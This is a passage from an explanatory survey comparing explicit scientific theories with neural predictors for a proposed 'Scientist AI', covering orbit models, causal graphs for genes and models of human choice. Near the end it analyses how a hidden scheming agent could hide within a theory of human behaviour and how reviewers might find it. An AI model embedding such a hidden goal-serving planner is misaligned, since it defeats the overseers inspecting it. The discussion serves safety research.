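On tasks with discrete actions, the three methods were almost equally accurate, but their planning scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.83. This fits Aguilar Martín's finding that a few errors in critical places can matter more than average accuracy. Agent2World, which scored best, has one AI agent write tests for the faults it notices and another test the simulator by acting in it. The other two methods rely on fixed tests or recorded runs.

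Accuracy fell to about a third with continuous actions. Each of these environments is itself a program, so a correct program exists, and the language model failed to write it from a description. That is a failure of search, or optimization error. GPT-4.1 mini was a small model even in 2025, and a current one might do much better. Hu and colleagues did not test a learned predictor, so their results do not show that a network would have done better.

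Some developers divide the work between code and networks. In *Code World Model* (2026), a coding agent writes and revises a program that keeps track of an invented world, and a learned video model turns the program's state into realistic pictures. A reader can inspect the program's rules but not how the video model draws the pictures. A scientist AI has the harder task of working in reverse, inferring the quantities in a theory from pictures or instrument readings, and a mistake there would give even a perfect program the wrong starting point.

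### Writing the rule or giving the answer

The ARC puzzles allow a closer comparison, because the same network can either write a program or answer directly. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, an unstated rule, such as "recolour the largest shape", turns the first grid into the second. The solver must apply the rule to a new grid. In induction, it writes a program that reproduces the examples and runs it on the new grid. In transduction, it predicts the output grid without stating a rule.

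Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, trained one network to write programs that solve puzzles and another to predict the answers directly. Both networks had the same architecture and were trained on the same artificial puzzles. Writing programs worked better when a puzzle required exact calculation or a combination of several ideas, while direct prediction worked better for fuzzier visual concepts, which are easy to recognise but awkward to define in code. Combining the two methods came close to human performance.

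That year's ARC competition had a similar outcome. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that the best entries using only one of the approaches scored around 40 percent, whichever they used, and that all the top entries combined them. Today's models are far stronger, so the 40 percent figure is only of historical interest, but the approaches may continue to have different strengths.

Induction has an advantage that the scores do not measure. A solver can run its program on the example grids and discard it if it fails, but it cannot check a direct prediction for the new grid this way. A program that passes may still be wrong, because several rules may fit three examples.

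More recent work uses exact rules to train the direct predictor. Schwoebel and colleagues further trained a language model on exactly labelled examples for each ARC puzzle. Its results improved with more training, but the improvement collapsed when they corrupted the labels. In a similar test with rules for transforming lists of numbers, a model trained on 128 rules solved 40 percent of tasks with rules it had never seen, compared with 6 percent after training on corrupted labels. Using explicit rules this way improves the network but doesn't make its answers easier to inspect.

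### What an orbit predictor learns

The case for writing theories down would be weaker if a network trained only to predict learned the right theory anyway. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by training a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the positions of planets it had not seen.

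Their test rests on the idea that a learner's assumptions show in how it extrapolates from a little data. A physicist who knows Newton's mechanics needs few examples to learn to calculate the force on a planet. So Vafa and colleagues trained the network further on a small sample of true forces, and its predictions for the remaining forces were poor. They then gave it a larger set of examples from 10,000 solar systems and used PySR, the symbolic regression program, to look for a formula that described its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to

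m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. PySR found a different formula for each of five samples. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which distance plays no part. The same procedure recovered Newton's law when the learner received the true masses, positions and velocities.

PySR returns some formula even when there is no law to find, so the five formulas are better evidence that the network had no single law of force than that it had five. An experiment with the board game Othello suggests why the network could predict accurately without a single law. Networks trained to continue games nearly always chose legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained one further to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but still got the set of legal next moves right, so it had kept as much of the position as it needed to predict legal moves.

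Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that small changes to the network's design can produce a different result. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated them as unrelated symbols, so it had to learn from data which bins were neighbours. It learned this too imperfectly to measure distances reliably, which it needed to do to calculate gravity. Liu and colleagues gave their network ordinary coordinates instead and added noise to its inputs during training so that it learned to recover from its own small errors.

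The network then predicted well but still did not use forces. It had learned the approach of Johannes Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. It computed the ellipse's shape from 100 past positions and continued the curve. The researchers could read the ellipse's dimensions from the network's internal activity with an R² of about 0.998 (1 is perfect), compared with about 0.9 for the force.

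Finally, they let the network see only the two most recent positions. Under Newton's laws these are enough, because for a short time step Δt

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²,

and the acceleration depends only on the current position. The network could no longer fit an ellipse well, and the force became readable with an R² of about 0.999. So a transformer can learn something close to Newton's mechanics, without anyone building in the law of gravity, if its designers make it forget the past.

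This reply weakens the claim that predictors cannot learn mechanisms, but the network that learned the force predicted less accurately than the one with the long history, because a force calculated from two points is more sensitive to noise than an ellipse fitted to 100. A developer who cared only about forecasts would have kept Kepler's version. Liu and colleagues suspect that Newton's version would predict better in situations outside the training data, but they did not test this. They also used a simpler set of orbits than Vafa and colleagues. They searched for the force inside the network, which required knowing what to look for, and did not test how the network adapted to new tasks.

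A program can use a theory that depends only on the current state without discarding earlier observations. Someone who writes Newton's law as code can use all 100 observations to estimate the planet's current position and velocity, and then run the law forward from that estimate. The transformer used one network for both inference and theory, so restricting the theory meant discarding data. The Scientist AI design keeps the two separate, which in this example would remove the loss of accuracy if the system could find Newton's law.

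## Causal graphs tested on experimental data

Physicists knew which quantities mattered to an orbit long before anyone trained a transformer on orbital data. Cell biologists, by contrast, have thousands of genes to consider and no law like Newton's. They usually look for an explicit theory in the form of a causal graph, which shows which genes control which others, and they can test it by switching genes off.

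### How a computer learns a causal graph

Suppose the naturalist records three quantities on many plots of the island: the number of B mice, the food left for A, and the growth of A. Each of the three pairs of variables can have no arrow, an arrow one way, or an arrow the other way, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 diagrams. In two of these, the arrows form a loop. The other 25 are directed acyclic graphs, in which no path of arrows leads back to its start. Five variables allow 29,281 such graphs, and ten allow about 4.2 × 10^18. A computer that scored a billion graphs a second would need about 130 years to score all the ten-variable graphs.

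Learning methods therefore use shortcuts. Some test for independence. If B affects A only through food, B's numbers and A's growth will be correlated across all the plots, but not among plots with the same amount of food. That pattern counts against a direct arrow between B and A. Other methods give each graph a score, typically a measure of how probable the graph makes the data minus a penalty for every arrow. They add, remove or reverse one arrow at a time until the score stops improving.

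Passive records often don't show which way the arrows point. Three graphs fit the naturalist's pattern equally well: B → food → A, the reverse A → food → B, and a graph in which food drives both. An intervention can distinguish them. If the naturalist removes B mice from some plots and the food there increases, only the first graph fits the result.

Real experiments are noisy, so a cautious system keeps a posterior probability for each graph instead of choosing one. If each of the three graphs starts with a probability of one third, and the observed increase in food had a probability of 0.9 under the first graph and 0.05 under each of the others, the first graph's posterior probability is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.9.

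### Sampling graphs with GFlowNets

Exact inference of this kind soon becomes intractable. Bengio's laboratory developed generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, to approximate it. A GFlowNet is a neural network that builds a graph in steps. It starts with the variables and no arrows, and at each step it either adds an arrow that doesn't close a loop or stops. It is trained to produce each graph with a probability proportional to the graph's score, which here is its prior probability times the probability it gives the data. If only three graphs were possible and their scores were in the ratio 6:3:1, the network should produce them in 60, 30 and 10 percent of runs, whereas a search for the best graph would return only the first.

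A naive sampler would produce large graphs too often, because it can add three arrows in six orders but a single arrow in only one. A GFlowNet corrects for this by treating the building of graphs like water flowing through pipes. Water enters at the empty graph and runs through the partly built ones, and an amount equal to each graph's score drains away there. Training adjusts a neural network until the water entering every graph equals the water leaving it. The network then adds each arrow with a probability proportional to the flow through that step. It visits only a tiny share of the graphs, so it has to generalise to the rest.

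Tristan Deleu and colleagues applied this method to causal graphs in 2022. They tested it on simulated systems of 5 and 20 variables and on measurements of 11 molecules in human immune cells. With five variables, they could check the samples against the exact posterior. Twenty variables allow about 2 × 10^72 graphs, so the method already handles problems far too large to enumerate, but these are still small compared with a human cell, which has about 20,000 genes.

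*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that, as of early 2025, researchers had tried these methods only on single-domain theories short enough for a network much smaller than the leading models to write, and that nobody had shown how to scale them further. The Scientist AI might not need one enormous graph, because each sample from its world model would describe only a piece of a causal model. That makes sampling easier, but the pieces would still have to fit together.

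### Graphs of gene control

The largest tests with real interventions use data from Perturb-seq. In this technique, biologists use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn down one gene in each cell, then count the RNA the cell has made from thousands of genes. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) used two such datasets of about 163,000 cells each. One covered interventions on 622 genes in a leukaemia cell line, and the other covered 383 genes in retinal cells.

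Nobody knows the true graph for these cells, so the team checked the predictions of each method's graph against cells they had held back. Turning down gene X should change the activity of gene Y if the graph has an arrow from X to Y, but not if it has no path from X to Y.

Methods that used the interventions did no better in these tests than methods that ignored them, even though interventions can in theory determine the direction of arrows that passive data cannot. GRNBoost, which has no basis in causal theory and uses decision trees to predict each gene from the others, ranked first on the leukaemia cells. It found most of the effects but also drew many false arrows. Sortnregress, which exploits differences in how much genes vary, ranked first on the retinal cells.

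This was partly a failure of search. Most of the causal methods could not handle all the genes at once, so Chevalley and colleagues split the genes into groups and ran the methods on each group. A gene in one group could then be an unseen common cause of two genes in another. Cells also contain feedback loops, which an acyclic graph cannot represent when all the measurements come from one moment.

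Sprengel and Velten (2026), in *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, asked why methods that work in simulations fail on data from real cells. The scores in the table are for simulated networks of ten genes without measurement noise. A score of 1 means a perfect graph. The last column gives the approximate ranking for 40 well-measured genes in real melanoma cells.

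| Method | How it finds arrows | Score on clean simulations | Ranking on real cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVICI | A network trained on synthetic causal models outputs a graph | 0.92 | Second (version trained on simulated genes) |
| DCDI | Gradient descent on a causal model without loops | 0.90 | Near random |
| Mean Difference | Compares each gene's average activity with and without the intervention | 0.80 | First |
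| GIES | Adds and removes arrows to improve a score | 0.76 | Near random |
| GRNBoost2 | Predicts each gene from the others | 0.53 | Third |

Larger networks and realistic noise each hurt the causal methods. With 40 simulated genes, GIES's score fell to 0.30, and DCDI could not finish within 48 hours on more than 50 genes. Simulated measurement noise hurt DCDI and AVICI badly but barely affected the two simplest methods. On all 221 genes in real cells, no two methods' graphs shared more than 4.8 percent of their combined arrows, so at most one graph could be nearly right.

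The success of Mean Difference only weakly supports causal graphs. The method draws an arrow from a gene to every other gene whose activity changes when biologists disable the first, whether the effect is direct or passes through other genes. The tests on real cells also measure changes in activity after an intervention, which favours a method based only on those changes.

### Deep networks against simple averages

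If causal graphs do badly on cells, the bitter lesson suggests that large networks should do well. Several groups have trained foundation models (large, general-purpose networks) on RNA measurements from millions of cells. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders tested five of these models and two other deep networks in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (2025).

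The first task was to predict what happens when biologists activate two genes together. The simplest baseline added the effects of activating each gene alone, on a logarithmic scale. If one gene doubles the output of a third gene and another triples it, this rule predicts a sixfold increase. All seven networks had substantially larger errors than the additive rule, even though they were trained on 62 of the pairs and the rule used no data from pairs. By definition, the rule can't predict which pairs will have effects that differ from the sum, but the networks were no better at finding these than a model that predicted no change.

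The second task was to predict the effect of turning down a gene absent from the training experiments. No network consistently beat a small linear model, or even the average over all the training experiments. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, also found that a simple baseline outperformed the leading deep networks. *Systema* reports that simple averages did about as well as established methods on ten datasets.

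The best method in the second task was the linear model after training on data from interventions in a different cell line. Training on millions of undisturbed cells helped only slightly.

As of 2025, simple statistics were outperforming both causal graphs and large networks on this problem. These results don't favour explicit theories either, because an average over experiments contains no mechanism and a small linear model mostly describes which responses tend to occur together.

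### What changed in 2026

Results are now more mixed. *Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells* (Stańczak and Niazi, 2026) reviews several networks that beat the simple baselines. TxPert, which uses graphs of known relationships between genes, outperforms the additive rule on unseen pairs. STATE, which was trained on a large collection of cells with and without interventions, outperforms averages and linear models in unfamiliar kinds of cells. In a benchmark of 27 methods on 29 datasets, the ranking depended on what the methods had to generalise to.

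Simple methods have been competitive in some of these tests. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (Sharma and Zelezniak, 2026) presents a linear model that predicts responses in unseen cell lines better than existing methods that use no outside biological knowledge. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, 2026) compares eight methods on six datasets. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, got the best overall results with inputs from the Gene Ontology, biologists' catalogue of what each gene does. The same forest with inputs from a foundation model came second. Both beat the linear model, but the team ran every method with its default settings, and tuning might have changed the order.

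This result is awkward for the bitter lesson, because knowledge that people wrote down outperformed knowledge that a network had learned. But the forest uses the human-written knowledge as input to an unstructured prediction and doesn't output a theory.

Some of the rankings also depended on a statistical mistake. Many methods predict one average profile per intervention, and the evaluation software copies it once for every cell in the experiment. With 100 copies and 100 comparison cells, treating the copies as independent measurements makes a standard test statistic about 7.6 times too large. On the score most affected, the winning method changed in 87 percent of evaluations when the team varied the number of genes counted.

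The best recent result for explicit structure comes from a hybrid model in *Latent causal diffusions for single-cell perturbation modeling* (Lorch, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It treats a cell as a system in which each gene's activity changes at a rate that depends on the other genes, plus random fluctuations. An intervention changes those rates, and the cell settles into a new balance. The model allows feedback loops between genes. It was tested on unseen pairs of genes in two screens, where it usually predicted the full spread of cell states better than the additive rule and two older deep networks. Its lead was clearest for pairs with surprising combined effects. For simple pairs, the additive rule did as well with far less computation. The comparison did not include TxPert.

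A neural network computes the rates, so nobody can read them directly. Lorch and colleagues extract a readable approximation afterwards, a table of direct effects that satisfies

direct effects × eventual change = −(initial push),

where the initial push is the change in rates just after the intervention. Enough different interventions determine every entry if the true system is linear. This separates direct from indirect effects, which Mean Difference cannot do. In a screen of leukaemia cells, the upstream gene's intervention changed the downstream gene for 66 percent of the 50 strongest arrows, compared with about 14 percent of all pairs. That check cannot confirm that an effect is direct, and the predictions still come from the network. A critic who reads the table is inspecting a summary of the theory.

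Predictors can also help people find causal graphs. According to *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models*, methods for finding gene networks missed fewer effects when they also used a neural network's predictions for experiments that nobody had run.

None of this measures the competitiveness tax. Stańczak and Niazi found no study that compares a model with prewritten biological rules to an otherwise identical model without them, with the same size, data and tuning. Predicting the effects of interventions also remains hard. *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026) finds that models reproduce a cell's overall state well but are only modestly good at predicting how an intervention changes it, especially in genome-wide screens.

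### Networks trained on synthetic causal models

A different approach puts the causal structure into the training data. TabPFN, whose second version appeared in *Nature* in January 2025, is a transformer that predicts missing entries in a table. To train it, its developers drew random causal graphs, gave every variable a random rule, generated a table from each graph, and had the network predict entries they had hidden. After training on millions of these synthetic tables, the network could fill in the gaps in a new table of up to about 10,000 rows in seconds, without further training. It often beat methods that engineers had tuned for hours.

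This is amortized inference over causal models. An ideal network of this kind would give the same answer as a slow calculation that weighted every possible causal model by its posterior probability. Do-PFN, also from 2025, extends the idea to interventions. It was trained on simulations of what happens when someone sets a variable from outside, and learned to predict the outcome from observational data. CausalPFN does something similar for treatment effects.

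The training cannot supply information that is missing from the data. When the naturalist always counted equal numbers of both species, three theories fitted the record equally well but predicted 600, 680 and 720 A mice one year after B was removed. If the three theories were equally common in the synthetic training data, the best single answer would be the average, about 667, and a well-calibrated network would also report the spread.

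The network's performance also depends on how closely the synthetic models resemble the real world. AVICI had the highest score on clean simulations of ten genes but did worse when the simulated measurements were noisy. A version trained on noisy simulated genes still ranked behind simple averages on real cells, and Sprengel and Velten consider generalisation beyond the training data its main challenge. Sharma and Zelezniak describe using TabICL, a tabular network related to TabPFN, to predict the effects of interventions in gene experiments from six sets of known facts about genes.

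AVICI outputs a graph, whereas TabPFN and its causal successors output only the answer. Without a graph, reviewers have less evidence for a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use), but they can still read the program that generates the synthetic models and see which kinds of cause the training covered. They can also generate new systems with known answers and measure how often the network is wrong or overconfident. For five variables, a computer can go through all 29,281 graphs and compare the exact answer with the network's.

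The reviewer can no longer criticise the theory behind a particular answer. If the network predicts that removing B will help A, nobody can check whether the prediction accounts for buried seeds. The reviewer would have to rely on the network's average reliability on synthetic cases, which might not represent an unfamiliar, dangerous action. A developer could also have the network output a graph, but the graph would be evidence about the answer only if the system computed the answer from it.

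### Choosing the variables

Every method in this section starts with a list of variables. The list leaves a lot out even in Perturb-seq, where one variable per gene seems the obvious choice because CRISPR can act on each gene separately. RNA counts do not show how much of a protein is active or whether a molecule has attached to a receptor, and either could be the common cause of two changes that look like cause and effect.

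Elsewhere the choice of variables is less obvious, and a bad one can make a causal question meaningless. Suppose the naturalist's graph has a single variable for the total number of mice. The effect of removing 100 mice on species A then depends on which mice are removed. Starting from 600 of each species, the mouse program predicts 522 A mice next year if all 100 belonged to species A and 613 if they all belonged to species B. No arrow from "mice" to "next year's A" can be right, however much data the naturalist collects, because the variable combines two populations with different effects.

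Choosing variables also enlarges the search. There are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to pick ten variables from a thousand candidates, and each choice allows 4.2 × 10^18 graphs. Some biologists reduce the problem by grouping genes that act together into modules, but then a person or an algorithm has to choose the groups.

In Murphy's system, a language model proposes the theories and chooses the hidden quantities in each one. Murphy scores the theories on how well they predict new experiments, not on whether they find the one true mechanism, because theories with different hidden quantities can predict almost the same results.

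In the Scientist AI, the variables would be statements about the world, in ordinary or formal language. People could read a graph of such statements, and a language model can suggest relevant statements without searching through every combination. Its suggestions would come largely from concepts that people already use, which is the kind of built-in content Sutton warns about. A network that invented its own variables would not be limited to those concepts, but its graph might connect quantities that nobody could name. Readers could then see how the variables were connected but not understand what the theory claimed.

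## Explicit and neural models of human behaviour

People wrote most of the text that a Scientist AI would learn from. Their writing depends on the facts, but also on what they know, what they want and what they expect readers to believe, so a theory that explains the text has to explain its authors too. Psychologists have found no laws of behaviour as short and accurate as Newton's laws of motion. Explicit theories are therefore most likely to fall behind neural networks in modelling human behaviour.

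People are also inconsistent and may answer the same question differently a day later, so even a perfect theory could only give probabilities. Researchers need to know both how often a theory is wrong and how much better any other model could do.

### What each restriction costs in risky choice

Suppose someone can take $9 for certain or a gamble that pays $20 half the time and otherwise nothing. The gamble pays $10 on average, yet many people would take the $9. Expected utility theory explains this by replacing each payoff x with a subjective value u(x):

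value of a gamble = Σ u(x) × p,

where p is the probability of payoff x. If u(x) is the square root of x, the certain $9 is worth 3 and the gamble about 2.2. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, also replaces p with a subjective weight, because people tend to give unlikely events too much weight.

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) measured how much such assumptions reduce accuracy. They collected people's choices in 9,831 problems of this kind, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier dataset. They kept each theory's formula but let neural networks learn the best curves for the values and weights. Then they relaxed the formula in steps, ending with an ordinary network that takes both gambles as input and predicts how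 many people choose each. Accuracy in the table is the share of problems in which a model correctly predicted which gamble most people preferred.

| Model | What it learns from the data | Accuracy | Points below the unconstrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | One curve for payoffs | 81.41% | 3.40 |
| Prospect theory | One curve for payoffs, one for probabilities | 82.33% | 2.48 |
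| Mixture of theories | Two curves of each kind, and when to use them | 84.15% | 0.66 |
| Unconstrained network | Anything | 84.81% | – |

Both classical theories assume that people value each gamble without regard to the other. The largest single drop in error came when the team removed this assumption.

The mixture of theories came from studying where a classical theory did worst compared with the network. The model blends two curves for payoffs and two for probabilities, in proportions that depend on the problem. If one gamble is better in every respect, the model gives a fixed probability that people will choose it. It recovered most of the lost accuracy and needed less data than the unconstrained network.

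It is not fully readable, because two small neural networks set the proportions. The fixed probability may also partly reflect inattention. Online participants seem to have chosen more randomly than people in laboratory studies, and networks trained on the online choices transfer poorly to laboratory data.

With as few problems as earlier experiments had, theories designed by people generally beat the networks, but the networks overtook them as the data grew. Learning theory predicts this crossover when a model's restrictions are only roughly right. The crossover can happen even with little data. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) recounts a competition in which fairly generic machine learning beat psychological theories after training on only 210 pairs of gambles. A theory can also help a network when data are scarce. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting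 Human Decisions* (2019), Bourgin and colleagues trained a network on a psychological theory's predictions before training it on human choices.

In a narrow enough task, a short theory may lose almost nothing. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, proposed a measure of this:

completeness = (error of a naive rule − error of the theory) / (error of the naive rule − lowest achievable error).

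They applied it to data in which people named the certain sum they considered as good as a simple lottery. According to *Over precise predictions cannot identify good choice models* (2022), a version of prospect theory removed almost all the avoidable error. The same family of theories left more of that error on Peterson's more varied problems.

### A language model trained on psychology experiments

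Centaur is a much more general predictor. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built it by further training Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion weights, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. The researchers then compared Centaur with established theories, each designed for a particular kind of experiment.

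The scores below are average negative log-likelihoods. A model that gives probability q to the choice a person made scores −ln q for that choice, so lower is better.

| Test | Centaur | Established theory | Llama before the extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Two-option task extended to three options | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.62 |

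In the first row, Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64 percent, and the theories gave it about 57 percent. Centaur predicted choices better than the theories in all but one experiment. The theories did slightly better than Llama before its extra training, so general knowledge from text was not enough to outperform them.

The comparison gives Centaur an advantage because Binz and colleagues gave each theory one set of parameter values for all participants, whereas Centaur reads a participant's earlier choices and can adapt to that person. In the last row, the theory also had to use values fitted to the two-option task, which a psychologist would normally refit.

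Critics doubt that Centaur learned much about how people think. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether reproducing people's behaviour shows that a model shares their mental mechanisms. Other researchers found that Centaur kept most of its accuracy when they removed the instructions or left only the participant's earlier choices. A network could do fairly well on such input just by predicting that people will repeat their earlier choices.

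Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, point out that those tests covered only four experiments each. They trained fourteen smaller models on Centaur's data and tested what information the models used in 27 experiments. When they hid what participants had seen and the feedback participants had received, but kept the earlier choices, the models lost 75.7 percent of what they had learned and did worse than chance. The models therefore relied on more than habits in participants' choices, but this does not show that they reason as people do. Oh and Gobet say such models "explain nothing about how a choice is generated".

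Their results on model size bear directly on the bitter lesson. For new people in familiar experiments, a model with 0.6 billion weights could match the team's reproduction of Centaur, and increasing the size to 14 billion weights improved the score by only 0.019. But on 18 unfamiliar experiments, larger models did clearly better, and only three of the fourteen models beat the best model not trained on human choices.

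Oh and Gobet suggest using such models to estimate a noise ceiling, the best score any model could achieve given how inconsistent people are. If the networks are near that ceiling in familiar experiments, more computation will not take them much further ahead of a good theory. Oh and Gobet could not rule out that the flat scores instead reflect a limit of the training method.

Binz and colleagues showed how a readable theory can catch up with a neural model. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing which of them each of four experts approved. Some experts were more reliable than others. A language model suggested that people count approvals and let the most reliable expert break a tie. This rule scored 181.7, compared with 72.5 for the neural model Centaur, on a measure that penalizes poor fit and adjustable parameters, so lower scores are better.

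The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In these, people had picked the product with fewer approvals but a more reliable expert behind it. The team replaced the strict rule with a blend:

score of a product = Σ [(1 − σ) + σ × 0.5^(k−1)] × a_k,

where a_k is 1 if expert k approves and 0 otherwise, and expert 1 is the most reliable. If only expert 1 approves of a product, it scores 1. If only experts 3 and 4 approve, it scores 2 − 1.625σ. A person with σ above about 0.62 will therefore tend to trust the best expert over the other two.

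This theory scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, with two adjustable numbers per person. This comparison gave the theory an advantage, because the team fitted those numbers to each participant and revised the rule after looking at their choices. The experiment also had fewer than 100 participants. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025) describes a system that automates the revision. It gives a language model the choices that Centaur predicts much better than the theory does, and the language model rewrites the theory's code.

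### Short programs for human and animal choices

Program search can also start from the behaviour itself. In a common experiment, a person or animal repeatedly chooses among a few options whose rewards change over time. The textbook theory stores a value for each option and updates it after every reward:

```
value[choice] = value[choice] + rate * (reward - value[choice])
```

With a learning rate of 0.3, a reward of 1 raises a value of 0.5 to 0.65, which makes the same choice more likely next time.

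Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, adapted FunSearch to write such programs for three species. For each species, the programs predicted choices better than the best theories scientists had designed. In a thread about the work, *Can LLMs be used to discover interpretable models* (2025), Castro described the programs as on par with a fully trained recurrent network, which carries a memory from one choice to the next. He also reported a trade-off between accuracy and readability, and said the team selected its final programs mostly for accuracy.

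DataDIVER, a 2026 successor, covers five datasets from humans, monkeys, rats and flies. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* reports that its programs typically gave the choice the subject actually made a probability 4.1 percentage points higher than the best handmade theories did. That figure is for programs selected only for fit, whereas DataDIVER's final programs also have to be simple, which may reduce the gain.

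A third system, GeCCo, has a language model write a theory as code after reading a description of the task. Oh and Gobet report that its programs matched or beat both Centaur and the best handmade theories. On small tasks, then, requiring a program seems to reduce performance very little, if at all.

Networks can also be made simpler. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, found that networks of one to four units often beat classical theories and matched larger networks on six tasks. When a network's whole memory is one or two numbers, a reader can plot how it changes after each reward.

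Human knowledge still helps the search. In *Automated Discovery of Interpretable Cognitive Programs underlying Reward-guided behavior* (2025), a related study of rats, prompts that suggested a reinforcement-learning framework led to better programs. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) adds checks that human modellers usually make themselves. Sutton would probably expect such help to matter less as language models improve.

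The AutoCog system also collects its own data. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) describes how AI agents argue for competing theories written as programs, design experiments to distinguish between them, run the experiments on people and then write a successor theory. AutoCog found that people become less sensitive to differences in a cue as its value rises, and a preregistered study with new participants confirmed this.

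### From laboratory choices to ordinary behaviour

These tasks are far simpler than most of what people do. The experimenter sets the goal, lists the options and repeats nearly the same choice many times. A four-option task allows four responses, whereas a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^94 sequences of 20 words. Writers also choose their own subjects and goals, and draw on years of experience that no transcript contains.

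Even Centaur's 160 experiments cover a small part of behaviour. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments are mostly about learning and decision-making, that many participants come from rich Western countries, and that the format excludes experiments that are hard to put into words. None of the program-writing systems described here tried to predict what a person would write in a letter or a news report.

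Peterson and colleagues suspect that psychological theories have stayed simple partly because data were scarce, and they expect the theories to become much more complex. A theory that predicts ordinary writing as well as a language model might then be too long to read. In that case, the small loss of accuracy that explicit models show in laboratory tasks would be a poor guide to the loss for a Scientist AI.

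### Why a theory of people contains agents

A program that predicts people well probably has to represent what they believe, what they want and how they choose actions to get it. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum makes a detailed proposal of this kind in *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026). He describes people as agents who use a model of the world to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of possible actions. Their world models include other people, who have world models of their own. Tenenbaum wants to write all this as probabilistic programs and use language models to translate between the programs and ordinary language. He says researchers have built the main parts only on a small scale, and that this approach is much less developed than scaling up language models.

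The approach also conflicts with the bitter lesson, because Sutton's essay lists simple ways of thinking about multiple agents among the things that developers should not build into AI systems. A Scientist AI could follow his advice by searching for a theory of agents instead of being given one, but the search would still have to succeed.

An example shows what a theory without goals would miss. Suppose that mice destroy much of a farmer's crop in one year out of five, and the farmer files a report every year. An honest farmer reports heavy losses only when they occur, while one who wants compensation reports them every year. If both kinds are equally common, 60 percent of reports from previously unseen farmers will claim heavy losses. A text predictor can learn that figure without modelling the farmers' motives, but anyone who wants to know what happened to the crop has to consider them.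 After a single report of heavy losses, there is an 83 percent chance that the farmer wants compensation and only a one-in-three chance that the losses were heavy.

The theory therefore needs a component that chooses statements, whether true or false, to serve a goal. This makes human data the hardest case for safety as well as for accuracy. The Scientist AI's length penalty gives less protection against a hidden schemer here, because a theory of people already contains the instructions for an agent. Suppose a general planning routine takes 5,000 bits, and a line that runs it with a different goal takes 50. Adding a schemer would divide the theory's starting probability by 2^5,050 if the theory lacked the routine, but by only 2^50 if it already contained it. Better predictions could offset the smaller penalty much more easily.

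A safety project therefore has a particular reason to want this part of the theory to be readable. In a well-organised program, a reviewer could find every line that runs the planning routine and check whose goal it serves. Using the routine to predict what the farmer will write is harmless, but the reviewer is looking for any line that uses it to choose the system's own answer. A language model that predicts people well may also have learned to represent their goals and plans, but the places where it uses those representations are not labelled in its weights.

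## What the scientist AI designs commit to

A reviewer can search a theory for every line that runs a planning routine only if the system writes its theories as programs. The current Scientist AI design does not require this. Bengio and his co-authors described the Scientist AI in 2023, 2025 and 2026, with different requirements each time.

### From a compact model to sentences

In 2023 Bengio and Hu began by arguing against building knowledge into AI systems "at the expense of scalability", a warning Sutton would endorse. But they did not think scale was enough. They cited a contest that had collected tasks, many involving reasoning, on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. Those models are long out of date, but Bengio and Hu's diagnosis did not depend on them. They argued that a language model uses one network both to model the world and to do inference, although a world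 model should be compact and an inference network large. They therefore wanted to separate the two.

They also wanted the world model to consist of reusable parts and to represent causes and its own uncertainty. It could still be a neural network. In their view, the old symbolic AI failed because it had no powerful network to do the inference, which differs from Sutton's explanation.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and his co-authors proposed a stricter design, which required theories to consist of logical statements that together form a causal model, with each statement linked to its direct causes. They allowed the statements to be in natural or formal language, and called the choice important but left it open.

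Assigning probabilities to statements avoids a problem with language models, which assign probabilities to wordings. "Species A will increase" and "there will be more A mice" mean the same thing, so a language model splits the probability between them. If it gives four such phrasings 0.2 each, the probability that the population will grow is 0.8, but no single phrasing has that probability. A system that scores statements gives the 0.8 directly. It can also multiply probabilities along an argument. If there is a 0.9 chance that B mice eat A's food, a 0.95 chance that removing them would then leave more food, and a 0.9 chance that A would then increase, the whole chain has a probability of about 0.77.

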